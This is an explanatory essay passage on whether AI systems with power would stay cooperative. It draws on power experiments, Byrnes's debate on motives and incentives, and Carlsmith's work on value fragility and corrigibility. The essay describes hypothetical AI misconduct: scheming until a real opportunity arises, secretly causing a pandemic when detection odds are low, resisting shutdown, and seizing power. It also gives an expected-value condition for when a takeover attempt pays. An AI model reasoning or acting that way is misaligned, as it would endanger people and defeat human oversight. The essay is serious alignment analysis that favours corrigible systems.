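Other research is less discouraging. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, on what happens when researchers briefly make people feel powerful. It found no significant overall effect on prosocial behavior, though the effect varied with how visible the behavior was to others. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports a positive effect, focusing on behavior that does not raise the helper's own status. But many experiments on power only ask people to imagine or remember having it, which Bendahan and colleagues consider a poor substitute for real control over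 someone's money.

An average near zero could also hide opposite effects in different people. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies, led by Tyler Sabey. The review found that power strengthens emotions and traits that leaders already have. If the same were true of AI systems, their character before they gained power would matter even more. But power affected the honest students in Switzerland as much as the others, which is a reason not to rely on this.

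### Autocrats and how they came to power

No leader in the Swiss experiments could take more than about $100, and all of them went back to being ordinary students afterwards. Dictators have had far more power, and some, such as Stalin and Mao, caused millions of deaths. But dictators aren't a random sample of humanity. As Bendahan and colleagues point out, power may corrupt people, or corrupt people may be more likely to seek it. Ruthlessness also helps would-be dictators defeat the rivals they usually face.

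Hereditary monarchs make a somewhat better comparison, because they didn't have to want power or fight for it. Still, they grew up expecting to rule, among people who flattered them.

How an AI system came to power would matter in a similar way. If developers gradually handed control to a system because it was useful, it would resemble a leader appointed by others. If one system among many seized control, it would be one disposed to take it, and dictators would be a better comparison. The average system's good behavior would then be weak evidence of how the system in charge would behave.

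Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who sometimes overthrow them. An AI system that ran its own factories and weapons would not depend on people in this way, so history has no example of the imbalance of power that people worried about AI have in mind.

### Whether motives or incentives keep people cooperative

Byrnes has debated an advocate of legal rights for AI systems about what makes human cooperation work. The advocate credits incentives and institutions, arguing that people rarely plot against one another because plots usually fail. If cheating reliably worked, others would copy the successful cheats until cheating became normal, as some students have done by handing in ChatGPT's work as their own. On this account, people invented property and contracts because they were useful, and only later came to feel that violating them was wrong.

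An AI system in a similar position should respect the law too, almost regardless of what it wants. Suppose a system about as capable as a person wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. People may switch it off if it steals them, so if it can own property and trade, it will probably end up with more by buying or making them openly.

Byrnes thinks people behave well mainly because of inner motives. Most people never consider committing theft or murder, so they don't calculate whether they could get away with it. If they studied the matter for months, as they might study economics, Byrnes suspects they would find crimes that paid well and carried almost no risk. They don't look for them because they want to do what the people they respect would approve of. Perhaps 1 percent of people lack this motive, and the other 99 percent will shame and punish them even when doing so requires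 some personal sacrifice. Punishment depends on that majority, because if 99 percent of people lacked the motive, nearly all police and judges would lack it too.

In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI system could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Suppose that getting caught would cost it everything. It would then have 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth on average, so a system that cared only about expected wealth would go ahead. More generally, if success multiplies a system's wealth by *k*, the crime pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below

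1 − 1/*k*

The chance of catching a system would have to be 50 percent to deter it from misconduct that would double its wealth, 90 percent for a tenfold gain and 99.9 percent for a thousandfold gain. Detection would have to become nearly perfect as the stakes rose, even though more capable systems would presumably be harder to catch.

The advocate replied that a pandemic would now hurt the AI as well, through a recession and a human backlash. Later, AI systems might find it easier to harm people but have less reason to, much as most of us have no reason to attack hunter-gatherers. They might also protect weaker minds because each of them could expect newer systems to overtake it. The comparison with hunter-gatherers isn't very reassuring, because settlers who wanted their land often drove them off it.

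Byrnes objected that without an inner motive to follow norms, there are only rules that someone has to enforce. A group of AI systems could agree to change those rules at people's expense. Even if rational parties prefer a bargain to a fight, the bargain could be extortion. As people had less to offer, the deal might eventually be a painless death in return for not resisting.

Fehr and Gächter's experiment supports both sides. Contributions collapsed without punishment, but people punished others even though they gained almost nothing by it. The selfish language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated under contracts, but they had no way to overpower the experimenters who enforced those contracts.

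Laws and trade could work well for AI systems that are roughly as powerful as people. But if nobody can punish a system, its own motives have to be good enough to make it behave well.

### Pride and the fear of getting caught

Motives that look like honesty may depend on a chance of getting caught. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

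The pessimist argues that people want others to admire them, and that a superintelligence with the same wish could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. The pessimist also uses Byrnes's honesty as evidence. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could possibly discover, so it would have no such picture to hold it back.

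The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character they admire, and they can't win that approval by brainwashing anyone. Byrnes has also noticed that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him, even if it annoys them, as long as he is confident he is right. This suggests that he mainly fears failing to be honest and correct, qualities he takes pride in. Byrnes traces such pride to Approval Reward, the innate pleasure in other people's good opinion.

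The pessimist doubts that pride can last without occasional contact with people who could catch us, because people start to behave strangely or badly when they are alone for too long or have unchecked power over others. The optimist thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for about 30 years. But Lee's power was far from absolute, so his example doesn't settle the matter. The optimist adds that even if people need such contact, engineers might find out why and build a machine that doesn't need it.

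Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the system develops in a particular way. The difference between pride and fear of getting caught matters because a ruthless system that is only afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a very good plan. But the evidence for pride comes mostly from one unusually scrupulous person's account of his own mind. The Swiss students made their choices anonymously, and for a few dollars many of them did what they had just called irresponsible, so any pride they felt wasn't enough to stop them.

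### Values that are nearly right

Some researchers think that an AI system that really cared about people, and kept caring after it gained power, could still bring about a terrible outcome if its values were slightly wrong. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization, which means an extremely powerful search for whatever best satisfies those values.

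Yudkowsky's standard example is a superintelligence that shares every human value except the desire for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it for people forever. He and Soares use the example again in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A small calculation shows why power matters here. Suppose someone has 1,000 days to fill and 1,000 kinds of day to choose from. The best kind is worth 10 points and each of the others is worth 9, but each time a kind of day is repeated, it is worth half as much as the time before. The best plan is to live each kind of day once, for a total of 9,001 points. A planner that ignores novelty would choose the best day 1,000 times. It would count this as 10,000 points, but the person would get about 20.

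If the same planner could change only ten of the days, the person would lose less than 1 percent of the total. A flaw that people would barely notice in a weak assistant could ruin everything if the system controlled the whole future. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice. It may have acted nicely in the situations it has met so far for reasons that would lead it to act differently once it had many more options.

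But leaving out a value is different from giving it slightly too little weight. Suppose the planner in the example cares about novelty but believes that a repeated day keeps 80 percent of its value instead of 50 percent. It would value the first repetition of the best day at 8 points, less than the 9 points for a new kind of day, so it would choose exactly the plan that the person wants. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific kinds of small difference. They show that some small errors would be disastrous, but not that most would be.

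Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI that has every human value except novelty, because engineers skilled enough to build one could almost surely also keep it from acting until they had finished. They think it should be possible in principle to build a system that aims at whatever people are trying to achieve, so that nobody has to list every value. But they expect AI systems trained with current methods to lack much more than one human value.

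### Whether any person could pass the same test

People also differ in their values, so the same reasoning might rule out giving absolute power to another human. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says that some of his friends would be happy for people to spend eternity repeating the best possible experience, or living in a perfect simulation with no contact with reality. Yudkowsky has used both as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their value. If these friends still held their views after careful reflection, each would be about as unsuitable a ruler, by Yudkowsky's standards, as a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

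People who agree on nearly everything can still want opposite futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both would give to charity and help the sick in everyday life, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a track for many stops, and then one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs.

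Many people are also partly selfish, and one person's wish to flourish is a different goal from another's. If every small difference in goals were fatal, you couldn't even trust yourself next year, because a book or a love affair might have changed what you want.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith draws this conclusion. One way to avoid it is to suppose that people's values would converge if they thought long and carefully enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. People are also much more like each other than like an AI, since they have similar bodies, genes and upbringings. This similarity surely helps, but nobody has shown how much is enough. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a future far better than paperclips.

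He instead concludes from the comparison that part of what looks like a problem with an AI's values is a problem with giving anyone enough power to take over. People have always relied on laws, checks and balances, and the fact that nobody could simply take over to live together peacefully, rather than on everyone wanting the same thing.

Having many powerful AI systems instead of one ruler would not be enough to protect people, since the systems might divide everything among themselves and leave people nothing. Carlsmith thinks good values need the backing of at least enough power to protect them.

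One reader replied that if adding powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, population growth would be bad too. Few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each of us would have a larger share of the power in the smaller world. The reader accepted that things could be very different if AI systems were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. But children start out weak and grow up among people, so the comparison is reassuring only for AI systems that join society on similar terms.

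### A system that refuses to take over

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith replies that an AI with flawed or strange values doesn't have to be fit to rule the world if people can trust it to refuse that power. Researchers use *sovereign* for an AI that rules by its own judgment and accepts no correction, and *corrigible* for one that lets people correct it and shut it down. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power applies even to a sovereign with perfect values, since it could do more good by taking over. Carlsmith wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely, which means without deceiving their developers, resisting shutdown or seizing power. He doesn't want them to build a sovereign, even a benevolent one.

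Whether a system tries to take over depends on more than whether it would like the result. Carlsmith lists four factors, which we can combine roughly as follows. Let *A* be how much the system values what it could do with the power, *p* its chance of success, *F* the cost of a failed attempt and *I* its aversion to the acts required. Let *S* be how much it values its best option if it behaves. It has reason to try only if

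*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*

Suppose *A* = 100, *F* = 50 and *S* = 40. With a 50 percent chance of success, a takeover attempt is worth 25 before we subtract any aversion. That is less than *S*, so even a system with no scruples would behave. With a 99 percent chance, the attempt is worth 98.5, and only an aversion of at least 58.5 would stop it. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume the second situation, in which the system risks almost nothing by attempting a takeover. He expects that developers can keep somewhat weaker systems closer to the first.

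The aversion Carlsmith has in mind is to actions, not results. An honest person refuses to tell a lie now, even if refusing will somehow lead to five lies later, whether their own or other people's. Similarly, an AI could obey an order to shut down even though it couldn't obey any orders afterwards. It could still work hard toward a distant goal when someone asked it to, because that is what following the instruction involves. In the same way, a good person may go to great lengths to save a child because that is what a good person does.

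Carlsmith thinks errors in this kind of motive matter much less than errors in a ruler's values. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI will make some odd judgments. But two honest people would also disagree about some bizarre cases, and trusting one of them wouldn't lead us to conclude that the other is dangerous.

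The AI uses schmonesty to rule out certain actions, then chooses among the rest on other grounds. It doesn't search for the most schmonest world possible. Similarly, an image classifier's slightly strange concept of a cat hardly matters when sorting photographs, but might produce something bizarre if we asked for the most catlike image possible. Even an AI that did look for the most schmonest action would have no obvious reason to take over the world, since it wouldn't be trying to bring about a particular future.

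Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has shown that corrigibility is fragile in the way values may be. An opponent would have to argue that a small change in an AI's reasons for refusing power would probably make it seize power, even if it had behaved perfectly in every test. The opponent would also have to explain why today's models behave as well as they do in unfamiliar situations.

### Objections that Carlsmith accepts

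Carlsmith agrees that some systems will have to pursue long-term goals, because people will want them to, and that a strong goal gives a system reason to look for ways around any restriction. If developers stop a system from lying, it may find a way to take over without lying. The danger would remain even if the system shared our best moral ideals, because there might be many routes to power that technically broke none of its rules.

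The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue worries that an AI that wanted people to feel pleasure, but also wanted to respect their norms, might gradually change those norms until people accepted something they would once have found horrifying. The optimist replies that an AI with enough foresight to do this would also notice what it was doing, and could object to the whole pattern. Byrnes treats this as a real danger that developers might avoid by giving the AI the right balance of motives.

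It is also hard to decide how strong a restriction should be. If an AI is only mildly averse to lying, it may decide that taking over the world is worth a lie. If the aversion is absolute, the AI may become so cautious about saying anything false that it is useless. Carlsmith would therefore give each restriction a large but limited weight. This is risky because, as the sum above shows, any limited aversion fails if the system values power enough and is sure enough of success. Baum and colleagues made a similar point about agents that treat breaking a rule as a drawback to weigh against gains.

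An AI's understanding of the world could also change so much that its concept of lying no longer applied, much as a machine that wanted diamonds might no longer be able to identify them after adopting a new theory of physics. And there may be something unnatural about a highly intelligent mind that always accepts correction. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that highly intelligent minds strongly tend to want to act for themselves, and he acknowledges that creating a permanent servant raises ethical questions.

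Scheming is harder to deal with, because an AI that behaves well only until it has a real opportunity to misbehave would pass every test. Carlsmith is very worried about this and thinks strange motives are one possible cause. Such motives would make even an honest system harder to predict.

At some point, developers may give a system its first real chance to do serious harm, and no earlier test will have been quite the same. To avoid making the system smarter at that same moment, Carlsmith wants developers to increase its abilities only where it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly, and then give it more freedom without changing it further. This would reduce the difference between the tests and the real situation, but it depends on developers knowing which options are dangerous and on companies being willing to wait.

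Carlsmith's case is strongest for systems that people can still partly control, because the fear of failure and the difficulty of taking over also discourage a takeover, so good conduct doesn't depend only on the system's motives. With full superintelligence, it would depend almost entirely on them. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he wants developers to try very hard to avoid relying on it. He wants them to use earlier, safer systems to find a way of building superintelligence whose motives people can understand and control much more precisely.
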